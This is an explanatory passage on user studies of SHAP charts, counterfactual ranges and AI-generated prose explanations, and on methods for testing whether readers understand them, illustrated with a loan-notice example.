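Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of SHAP variant matters to the people who read the charts. Their 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on card fraud, consumer credit, home equity loans, income and health risks in pregnancy.

The screen showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values and short reasons generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the case's feature values. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. All eight variants used the same layout, and some reviews had no explanation, as a control.

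The last three columns below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| How the variant fills in absent features | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
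| Averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values within a range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the output | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Only cases with a particular output | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

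No variant reliably improved accuracy, but several raised participants' confidence. Conditional SHAP raised it most, with an odds ratio of 1.58. If participants would otherwise have rated their confidence as strong in 40% of reviews, this ratio would raise the figure to about 51%.

The variant that used zeros had the best deletion score and the lowest clarity. If people called 70% of average explanations clear, its odds ratio of 0.57 would mean they called about 57% of its explanations clear. The variant with the best insertion score had the second-lowest clarity, while the clearest variant tied for the worst insertion score. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed individual cases, none of the standard measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Charts that concentrated the credit on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume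 that shorter explanations are easier to understand.

A team therefore can't use a deletion score to predict how clear users will find a chart. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues go further and call such measures "insufficient for predicting downstream human impact". Their evidence is ratings of clarity and confidence, which a faithful explanation need not raise. No variant detectably changed users' accuracy, so the study could not show whether more faithful variants lead to better decisions. Deletion and insertion scores remain useful for checking the explanation against the model, as they were designed to do.

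The accuracy results are also imprecise. The variant with the highest odds ratio, 1.19, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7, calculated from the reported standard error. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval would put their accuracy with this variant between about 71% and 84%.

Another limit is that the charts showed estimates of the SHAP values, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues produced with neural networks to save time. The top feature in these estimates matched that of a slower, more careful calculation only 63% of the time for conditional SHAP, and 53% of the time for the variant based on values that would change the output. These two variants were the most likely to show the wrong top feature, yet they raised people's confidence the most.

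### How accurate an explanation has to be

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled how accurate explanations were to test whether accuracy matters to users. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. Each line contained a peak for class A or a valley for class B, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A highlighted band showed people where to look.

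One group saw the band in exactly the right place. For the others, Baer and colleagues shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part of the line. Everyone practised on 20 lines and saw the AI's answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback.

| Share of the band in the right place | Correct predictions (50% expected by guessing) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
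| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People who saw either of the two least accurate bands were close to guessing, so they learned almost nothing about the AI from a badly wrong explanation. Baer and colleagues could rule out a difference of 10 percentage points or more between these two groups. Improving an explanation may therefore help users little if it is still poor afterwards. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, as the interval ran from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. These percentages don't transfer to SHAP charts, because a shifted band on an artificial line is a different kind of error from a wrong SHAP value.

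Even when the explanation was accurate, with a perfectly placed band, many people predicted no better than chance, and only 14 of the 51 in that group could say that the AI was using peaks and valleys. That group was the only one in which people's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted. A satisfaction questionnaire may therefore be least informative when an explanation is inaccurate and a team most needs a warning.

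### Why the counts in medicine look better

Medical reviews can give a more favourable impression. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 34 studies that explicitly measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions or diagnostic accuracy. They classed 23 of the results (68%) as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. That share of positive results seems hard to reconcile with an average effect of 0.09.

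Much of the gap may come from the comparison group, because the review includes studies that compare explained AI with no AI, as well as studies that compare it with unexplained AI. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The AI's answer accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained, and the 0.8 gained with the heatmap was not statistically significant.

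The same thing can happen with a treatment decision, as a study of insulin dosing shows. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians choose doses for 40 patients and compared their choices with an expert panel's.

| | No AI | AI's dose | AI's dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
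| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The fall in error from the first column to the last was significant, but the part that came from adding the explanation was not. Clinicians saw the same patients in each round, with at least a week between rounds, so practice may have contributed to the fall.

Many of the imaging studies were also small, and the median number of clinicians was 10. Ud Din and colleagues rated 60% of the imaging studies as having a high risk of bias, and they automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than 10 clinicians. Small studies produce more extreme results by chance, and researchers may be more willing to publish the favourable ones.

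The better studies in the review are less encouraging. Besides the study of neurosurgeons, the low-risk group includes a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, whose accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. In another, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

Finally, the 68% comes from vote counting, in which every study counts equally, whatever the size of the study or its effect. A gain of 1 point among six clinicians counts as much as a gain of 10 points among 60. Ud Din and colleagues considered the studies too different for a meta-analysis, which would have weighted them.

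The results are different when only larger studies are counted. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 clinicians or other health professionals. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations affected performance, five (38%) found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. This is still a vote count, and it covers many kinds of explanation.

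### When the model or the explanation is wrong

Users' average accuracy can also rise while they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. Without an explanation, users accept 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so they are right 78% of the time. With an explanation, they accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 80%, but they catch 40% of the model's mistakes instead of 50%. In medicine or lending, the additional missed mistakes may matter more than the additional right answers users accept.

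Jackson and colleagues found evidence of this problem in three studies, where explanations made clinicians perform worse when the AI was wrong. But in two other studies, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, as they should. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of explanations for language models' answers, describes how a poor explanation can alert people to a wrong answer, while a credible one can persuade them to accept it. In that study, people who trusted the AI more did worse.

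Only six of the 51 imaging studies were explicitly designed to measure whether explanations made clinicians too ready to accept wrong outputs. In one of the six, 10 clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong.

An explanation can also be wrong when the model's answer is right. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Imperfections of XAI* with 136 people who identified birds from photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, either a text or a set of example images. Some explanations did not fit the suggested species. These wrong explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help. Baer and colleagues report that in a bird-identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues, wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly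 among non-experts.

Expertise may protect users less against an unfaithful SHAP chart than against a description that doesn't fit the suggested bird species, which a birdwatcher can notice. A loan officer can't tell from a sensible-looking chart that the model really used the postcode.

Wrong explanations can harm users' decisions even after they stop using the AI. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study of 160 people, participants who saw wrong explanations beside correct advice picked up flawed ways of reasoning and did worse at the task afterwards. A team that expects users to learn from explanations should therefore also test them on later cases without AI.

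In 10 of their insulin cases, He and colleagues made the explanations wrong by randomly re-pairing features with contributions. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes reversed, and less experienced clinicians were especially vulnerable. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much the doses themselves got worse.

Another concern is that He and colleagues had adjusted their "correct" explanations to agree with medical knowledge. For one patient, the original calculation gave a combination of past insulin and blood glucose a negative contribution to the recommended dose. Doctors considered this medically wrong, so the researchers added a constraint that made the contribution positive. The constraint changed the explanation but not the dosing model. If the model had responded in the wrong direction, the adjustment hid a fault that clinicians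 needed to know about. The rise in confidence from 7.79 to 8.49 is therefore not clearly an improvement.

### When explanations help

An explanation is most likely to help when it makes the model's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by checking. If checking takes nearly as much work as doing the task alone, many will accept the answer unchecked.

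A lender can estimate the time it takes to find each error. Suppose its model is wrong in 10 of every 100 applications, and a full review takes 10 minutes and finds every error. Reviewing all 100 takes 1,000 minutes, or 100 minutes per error found. If each explanation points to a debt record that an officer can look up in two minutes, and these checks expose eight of the 10 errors, the time falls to 25 minutes per error. If officers instead spend two minutes reading a chart for each application and find only one error, they spend 200 minutes per error, twice as long as with full reviews.

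By this reasoning, a SHAP chart often gives an officer little to check. The officer can't see the calculation behind "Debt: 40 points", but can check the file for the debt when told that "this refusal depends on a £5,000 debt reported in March". A correct record doesn't prove that the refusal was right, so this approach works best for errors that come from wrong data.

Some explanations encourage checking by giving people something to compare. Ud Din and colleagues describe one that presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and another that showed similar past cases. These produced the only two positive results among the six explicit tests of safety, but the studies had just 10 and 16 participants. Haag's larger analysis found no significant advantage for explanations by example.

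Feedback may help too, because it shows users when to trust the model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI to look for synergy, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is a harder standard than Haag's, since an explanation can improve users' decisions and still leave them less accurate than the AI's.

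In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases without practice and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies had a condition in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, the average synergy was −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

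The results suggest, but do not prove, that explanations and feedback work better together. No study varied feedback within the same experiment, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. The positive figure also comes from only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback.

Feedback can't make up for a bad explanation, at least over a short period. During practice in Baer and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw the AI's answers, but only the group with fully accurate explanations clearly beat chance, which it did within seven lines.

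Loan officers may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays or defaults. A lender could give them faster feedback by training them on old loans whose outcomes it already knows. Officers would see the application, the model's output and the explanation, make a decision, and then learn whether the borrower repaid. The lender could then test them without feedback on different loans and compare their decisions with those of officers who had the same training without explanations.

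## Revising explanations in rounds for different readers

When users misread an accurate explanation, the team has to present it differently while keeping it accurate. A rejected loan applicant, a loan officer and the engineer who maintains the model want to know different things, so a version that helps one of them may mislead another. Revision works best in short rounds, in which the team finds out how one group of readers misunderstands the current version, changes it and tests it again.

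### The revision cycle

1. Find out what the readers want to know. Ask a few of them what they would use the explanation for, and turn the answer into a question about the model, such as "What would have to change for the lender to approve me?"
2. Draft an explanation that answers the question, and write down exactly what it claims about the model.
3. Watch about six people use the draft while they think aloud. Ask them what they would do next, because people who have misunderstood something often say that they understand it.
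4. Group their mistakes by what went wrong.
5. Revise the draft, starting with the most harmful mistake.
6. Check every statement in the new version against the model, along with anything a reader could reasonably infer from it.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with new people until serious mistakes are rare. Then run a measured test with comparison groups, in which participants work silently.
8. Stop if the results meet targets that the team set before the test. Otherwise return to step 4, or to step 1 if readers turn out to have a different question.

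Six people are enough to reveal common mistakes. If a third of readers make a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of six makes it is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91%. For a mistake that one reader in ten makes, the chance is only 47%, which is one reason to finish with a larger test.

Sorting the mistakes helps because they need different remedies.

| What went wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
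|---|---|---|
| The reader mistakes what a number means | Takes a SHAP value for the effect of removing the feature | State the effect of removing it |
| The reader mistakes the layout | Takes three alternative applications for one applicant's history | Label them as separate alternatives |
| The reader applies the explanation too widely | Assumes late payments affect every applicant equally | State which application it covers |
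| The reader plans an unhelpful action | Tries to change something the model doesn't use | Name changes that would alter the decision |
| The reader ignores the explanation | Decides from the application alone | Shorten it, or remove it if it doesn't help |

The sixth step is easy to skip when only a few words have changed, but a small rewording can change the claim. For the applicant who scores 70 under the rule 10 + 20D + 40DL, the statement "Late payments account for 20 of the 60 points between your score and the reference" is true. "Late payments added 20 points" is shorter but ambiguous. "Without late payments, your score would be 20 points lower" is clearer but false.

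### A loan notice in three rounds

The readers and their answers in this illustration are invented, but the scores come from the same loan model. The applicant has high debt and late payments. A higher score means higher risk, and the lender approves scores of 25 or less.

In the first round, the notice reads: "Your risk score was 70. Main reasons: high debt (40 points), late payments (20 points)." Six people imagine they have received it. Four expect that clearing the late payments would lower their score by 20 points, and one of them decides that this isn't worth the trouble. The score would actually fall by 40, because the SHAP value for late payments includes only half of the extra points that the model adds when both problems are present.

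For the second round, the team replaces the SHAP values with the effects of single changes: "Without the late payments, your score would have been 40 points lower. Without the high debt, it would have been 60 points lower." Running the model on the two changed applications gives scores of 30 and 10, so both statements are true. Six new readers avoid the original mistake but make others. Three assume that removing the late payments would get them the loan, although a score of 30 is still too high. Two add the numbers and expect the score to fall by 100. One plans to pay the overdue amount that week, but the lender counts any late payment from the past 12 months, even if the customer has since paid it.

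The third version reads: "Your risk score was 70, and we approve scores of 25 or less. The main reasons were your high debt and your late payments. Without the late payments, your score would have been 30, which is still too high. Without the high debt, it would have been 10, which is low enough even with the late payments. A late payment counts for 12 months, even after you have paid it." The team runs the model on the application with late payments but without high debt, and confirms the 12-month rule with the people who prepare the data. Six more readers make no serious mistakes.

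The team then gives 100 new people the first version and another 100 the third, and asks both groups which single change would have led to approval. It had already decided to stop revising if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for correct answers with the third version was at least 70%. Thirty people answer correctly with the first version and 80 with the third. The interval for the third runs from about 72% to 88%, so the team stops. Because the third version states the answer, as a notice should, the result shows that people can find and use it, but not that they could predict the model's score for another applicant.

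Suppose the team had also asked readers whether the notice was clear, and 75% had said yes for the first version and 65% for the longer third version. If the team had chosen by that rating, it would have kept the first version, which most people misunderstood.

A team should also stop if several rounds bring no improvement. It can then drop the explanation and answer readers' most common question with a test result.

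### Why the best-liked version may be inaccurate

If a team keeps the version that readers like best in every round, it selects for appealing text, whether or not the text is true. Jin and colleagues object to selecting explanation methods for plausibility, and the same objection applies to selecting wording.

The lender's other model, which uses only the postcode, shows how this can happen. The first draft reads, "Your postcode added 60 points to your score." This is true, but readers find it unfair. The team tries "The area where you live added 60 points", which is still true but sounds gentler, and readers prefer it. They like the next version, "Financial risks in your area added 60 points", even more. But the model has no information about financial risks in any area, so the notice now gives a false reason that hides a problem with the model.

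People can also like an explanation without judging the model's outputs well. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians reviewed predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to go to hospital. They preferred SHAP to two other kinds of explanation because it was simple. On average they agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of the predictions differed from what doctors had decided for those patients. They must therefore have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they agreed with every correct one. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused this, but the clinicians' preference for SHAP isn't evidence that they judged the predictions well.

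Ratings are still useful at the end. If two versions are equally accurate and readers understand both equally well, the team may as well use the one readers prefer.

### Data scientists and engineers

Technical readers can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two tools, the SHAP software package and a tool that fits models that add up a separate curve for each feature. They observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

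In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo's group tested whether explanations help people debug models. They used four kinds of fault: a misleading clue in the training data, wrong training labels, weights reset to random values, and inputs unlike the training data. In a study with 54 people, participants failed to identify defective models from feature attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions. The group also warns against debugging by eye, because a model's heatmap for an unfamiliar kind of input can look much like one from a model trained on such inputs.

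A 2024 study by Ehsan and colleagues found that people put unwarranted faith in numerical explanations whether or not they had a background in AI (described in Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*). So a team can't skip testing explanations with engineers just because they know what a Shapley value is.

A good test of an explanation for engineers is whether they can use it to find a planted fault without being told what kind to look for. In their 2022 study of planted shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues point out that explanations often reveal a misleading clue that someone already suspects, but are poor at revealing an unexpected one. An engineer who knows to look for a suspicious branch code has a much easier task than one told only to check the model.

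The test should include sound models and a group without explanations. Suppose there are two groups of 20 engineers, and every engineer inspects two faulty models and two sound ones. Each group then makes 40 judgements of faulty models and 40 of sound ones.

| | Without SHAP charts | With SHAP charts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models that engineers reject | 26 of 40 (65%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Sound models that engineers reject | 16 of 40 (40%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
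| Difference | 25 percentage points | 25 percentage points |

In this invented example, engineers with charts catch more faulty models, but they also reject more sound ones. The charts make them more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart. The team should also ask the engineers to name the fault, since someone may reject a faulty model for the wrong reason.

Before that test, the team can check for basic misreadings of the chart by asking readers which output the values explain, what the reference is, and whether a SHAP value of zero means that the model ignores the feature.

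### Choosing a format for other readers

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found in *CoAX* that a simpler chart isn't always easier to use. They compared two kinds of bar chart in a forward simulation task with five features, such as the alcohol content and acidity of a wine. One kind had bars for and against the model's output, as a SHAP chart does. The other showed how important each feature was, but not its direction.

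First, 20 students thought aloud as they predicted the model's outputs. Two of the researchers labelled the students' remarks and grouped them into strategies, which the third reviewed. Everyone who saw bars with a direction added them up, at least roughly. Students who saw bars showing only importance used several strategies. Some looked for earlier cases with similar values on the most important features, and some guessed each bar's direction before adding. Others looked for patterns in the bars alone and ignored the feature values. One student decided that the wine was one type whenever acidity (labelled "Vinegar Taint") was more important than alcohol. Some gave up on the explanation.

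Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people and identified the strategy that best matched each person's answers. When the bars showed only importance and not direction, 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset, best matched a strategy that ignored the bars. People generally predicted best with bars that showed direction. Leaving out direction to simplify a chart can therefore make it harder to use.

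The result is weaker evidence that people understood the model, because they could predict its output by adding up the bars without knowing what would change it. The researchers excluded another 165 people, a third of everyone they tested, for failing questions about the interface, but a lender can't exclude applicants who find its notices confusing.

Asking people what would change the output is a harder test. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), people predicted a model's output or changed one feature to alter it. They saw weights to multiply by each feature's value, a decision tree of if-then rules, or both. First, 24 students thought aloud as they worked, revealing three strategies for predicting the output and four for changing it. A quantitative test then collected 27,600 answers from 340 people.

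Weights helped most with a model that rated wines, where the features had fairly simple, straight-line effects. Rules helped most with a model that classified mushrooms, where the effects were less regular. People found the rules harder to remember than to read, so they predicted less accurately once the tree was off the screen. With either format, they did worse at changing the output than at predicting it. A team that writes notices for rejected applicants should therefore test whether readers can work out how to change the output, because applicants want to know what to change.

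### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. It usually gives one alternative, such as "With a debt of £4,000, you would have been approved." A range, such as "With a debt between £3,000 and £5,000, you would have been approved," gives the reader more options and describes more of the model's behaviour.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds with 236 people who estimated house prices with a model's help. Each person saw SHAP values, single alternatives, ranges or no explanation.

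| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimate the true price after seeing the model's prediction | Only the group with ranges had significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations |
| Predict the model's output for new houses | No significant difference between groups |
| Choose whether to use the model's estimate or their own | The group with ranges chose the model more often than the group without explanations |
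| Make the same choice with three of the ten features hidden | No significant difference between the groups with explanations and the group without |

The abstract describes ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations, but the differences between the three kinds were not statistically significant. Röber and colleagues also treat the first task as a measure of how well people understood the model, but people could do well on it just by staying close to the model's prediction, which was on the screen. The second task is a better measure of understanding, and the ranges made no clear difference on that task.

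The third result isn't clearly good news either. People tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates, so relying on the model may have been sensible. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge they couldn't tell whether the extra trust was justified. A lender that wanted to use ranges would need to test them with applications its model gets wrong. It would also have to run the model on values throughout each range, since a statement about a range is a much broader claim than one about a single value.

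### Novices and experts using the same tool

*Explaining AI Without Code* describes a test of DashAI, software for training models without programming. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten novices and ten machine-learning experts to produce and analyse three kinds of explanation. All 20 completed the task on how important each feature was to the whole model, and 16 completed the task on KernelSHAP, which explained single predictions.

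Novices rated the explanations higher than experts did, although the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). Experts complained more about missing detail. The tool may have suited novices better, or novices may have been less likely to notice what was missing. It's unclear which is true, because the study measured satisfaction and trust but didn't test whether people had read the explanations correctly. Abarca and colleagues also report that explanations made the model seem more predictable, but they had no comparison group, because every participant saw explanations.

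If a tool has both novice and expert users, the team could ask everyone the same questions about the model and compare the wrong answers. If novices mistake SHAP values for the effects of changing the inputs, they need different wording. If experts can't tell which reference data the tool used, they need an extra line identifying it, which novices may not need to see.

### More detail on demand for clinicians

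In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 15 cardiovascular staff compared three explanations of one patient's risk of worsening heart failure: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactual inputs, and an anchor, which is a rule stating conditions under which the model gives a particular output. Twelve of the staff ranked SHAP first. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.26 for SHAP, 2.20 for the counterfactuals and 2.53 for the anchor.

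Eight of the 15 wanted more than one kind of explanation. One suggested showing SHAP by default and opening the counterfactuals with a click. This would suit busy staff, who praised the chart for being quick to read and complained that the table had too many digits.

The interviews also revealed misreadings. Seven people were unsure about part of the SHAP chart, such as what a SHAP value was. Six read the three counterfactual rows as measurements over time, although each row was a separate alternative. A doctor worried that colleagues might give a blood transfusion because the table showed a lower risk with more haemoglobin. The same doctor noticed that one alternative had a sodium level too high to survive. Better labels would address the first two problems. The last two require limits on which changes the software may propose, and a clear statement that the changes are not treatment advice.

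The study measured only opinions about a single case, so a further test is needed to find out when clinicians open the extra detail. One clinician said they would add the other explanations if the first wasn't immediately convincing. If most clinicians do the same, they will check predictions that surprise them but accept wrong ones when the first explanation is convincing. The team could test this by including wrong predictions with plausible charts and recording how often clinicians look further.

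### When clinicians see conflicting explanations

A doctor who opens a second explanation may find that it disagrees with the first. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about such cases, showing them correct alerts that a patient was getting worse. Each alert came with three main factors from two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. For another, both methods included the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

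The clinicians weren't much concerned by the disagreement, as long as the alert was right. They would examine the patient anyway, and some pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. For 12 of the 14, trust depended on whether the system agreed with their own thinking, and one preferred an explanation because it "fits with my ground truth".

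This reaction is reasonable if an alert only means "go and look at this patient". It would be riskier if the clinician used the explanation to choose a treatment, or if a lender used it to choose the reasons for a refusal. The clinicians also knew that the alerts were correct, so the interviews can't show whether a conflict between explanations would help them notice a false alarm. An explanation that matches the vital sign behind the alarm isn't necessarily faithful either, because the model may have relied on something else.

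When two explanations conflict, a team should first find out why, using the checks on outputs, reference data and sampling error described earlier. It shouldn't leave readers to choose the one that fits their expectations. If both explanations are correct but answer different questions, the team can label each with its question. If one is wrong, the team should remove it.

### Language models that turn charts into prose

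Many teams now use a language model to describe SHAP charts in ordinary sentences. Readers tend to like these descriptions, but the two most relevant studies measured only how well people thought they understood.

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, December 2025) tested software that sends SHAP values, charts and background information to GPT-4o. Five lay people and two doctors used a 1-to-5 scale to rate how understandable they found explanations of a model that predicts liver disease.

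| | SHAP chart alone | With a general description | With a description that used background information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

With seven participants, these averages are only a rough guide. The doctors could already read the chart fairly well and preferred shorter text, which may help in tailoring explanations. But no one was tested on whether the text helped them read the chart correctly.

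In the larger study, by Truss and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol described seven charts, including SHAP charts, heatmaps and a LIME explanation, and 128 participants rated each chart with and without the description. With the description, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Almost all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in perceived understanding.

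Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding. They recommend testing comprehension, the ability to spot errors, and reliance, especially where mistakes would be serious.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers asked the language model to end by describing how the explanation helps users, and to include any improvements in accuracy from the original studies. For a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, the text included the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This could make people trust the prediction more even if they learned nothing about the heatmap. Of the seven cases, the circuit board also showed the largest rise in perceived understanding. A team should leave such claims out of an explanation, or give them to the comparison group as well.

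### Checking the prose

Truss and colleagues distinguish between a chart that misrepresents the model and text that misrepresents the chart. The earlier tests cover only the first problem, so a team that generates prose also needs to check the text against the chart.

Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the model's average output with its output for the patient, so they added definitions of both to the instructions. Even with such safeguards, one description stated that a patient's high level of a liver enzyme was "possibly due to alcohol use". SHAP values can't show why a patient has a high enzyme level, but a patient who read that description might reasonably think the model had found signs of drinking.

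The loan example shows how to check for such errors. The chart gives debt 40 points, late payments 20 and postcode 0. Suppose a language model writes: "Your late payments, probably caused by unemployment, were the main reason for your score. High debt added slightly to it, and your postcode lowered it."

| Check | What to compare | Error in this text |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Whether each feature raised the score, lowered it or did neither | The postcode has a value of 0 but supposedly lowered the score |
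| Order | The ranking in the text and in the chart | Late payments come before debt |
| Size | Numbers and words such as "slightly" with the values | Debt accounts for 40 of the 60 points, which is not slight |
| Invented causes | Every reason or fact with the chart and the application | Neither mentions unemployment |

The team can automate much of the first three checks if it asks the language model to list each feature's direction, rank and size alongside the text. It still has to confirm that the list and the text agree, and decide what vague words mean, for example by allowing "slightly" only for less than 10% of the total difference. Invented causes are harder to detect automatically, so a person should read a sample of the texts and mark every statement that the supplied information doesn't support.

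A language model may write what is usually true instead of reading the chart's values, and ordinary charts may not reveal this. To test for it, the team can include some charts with surprising values, such as one where late payments lower the risk score. If the text still describes late payments as raising the score, it doesn't reflect the chart. The team should generate several texts from each chart, because the wording can vary between runs. If a random sample of 300 texts contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

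A written explanation that passes all four checks can still mislead, so the team also has to watch people read it. For example, "Your late payments added 20 points" has the right sign and size, but readers misunderstood that wording in the first round of the loan notice.

For a short notice, it may be simpler to write fixed sentences and let ordinary software fill in the scores, as the lender could do with its third version. This prevents the notice from including a made-up period of unemployment. The team needs to check the wording only when it revises the notice, though the software still has to run the model for each applicant to get the scores right.
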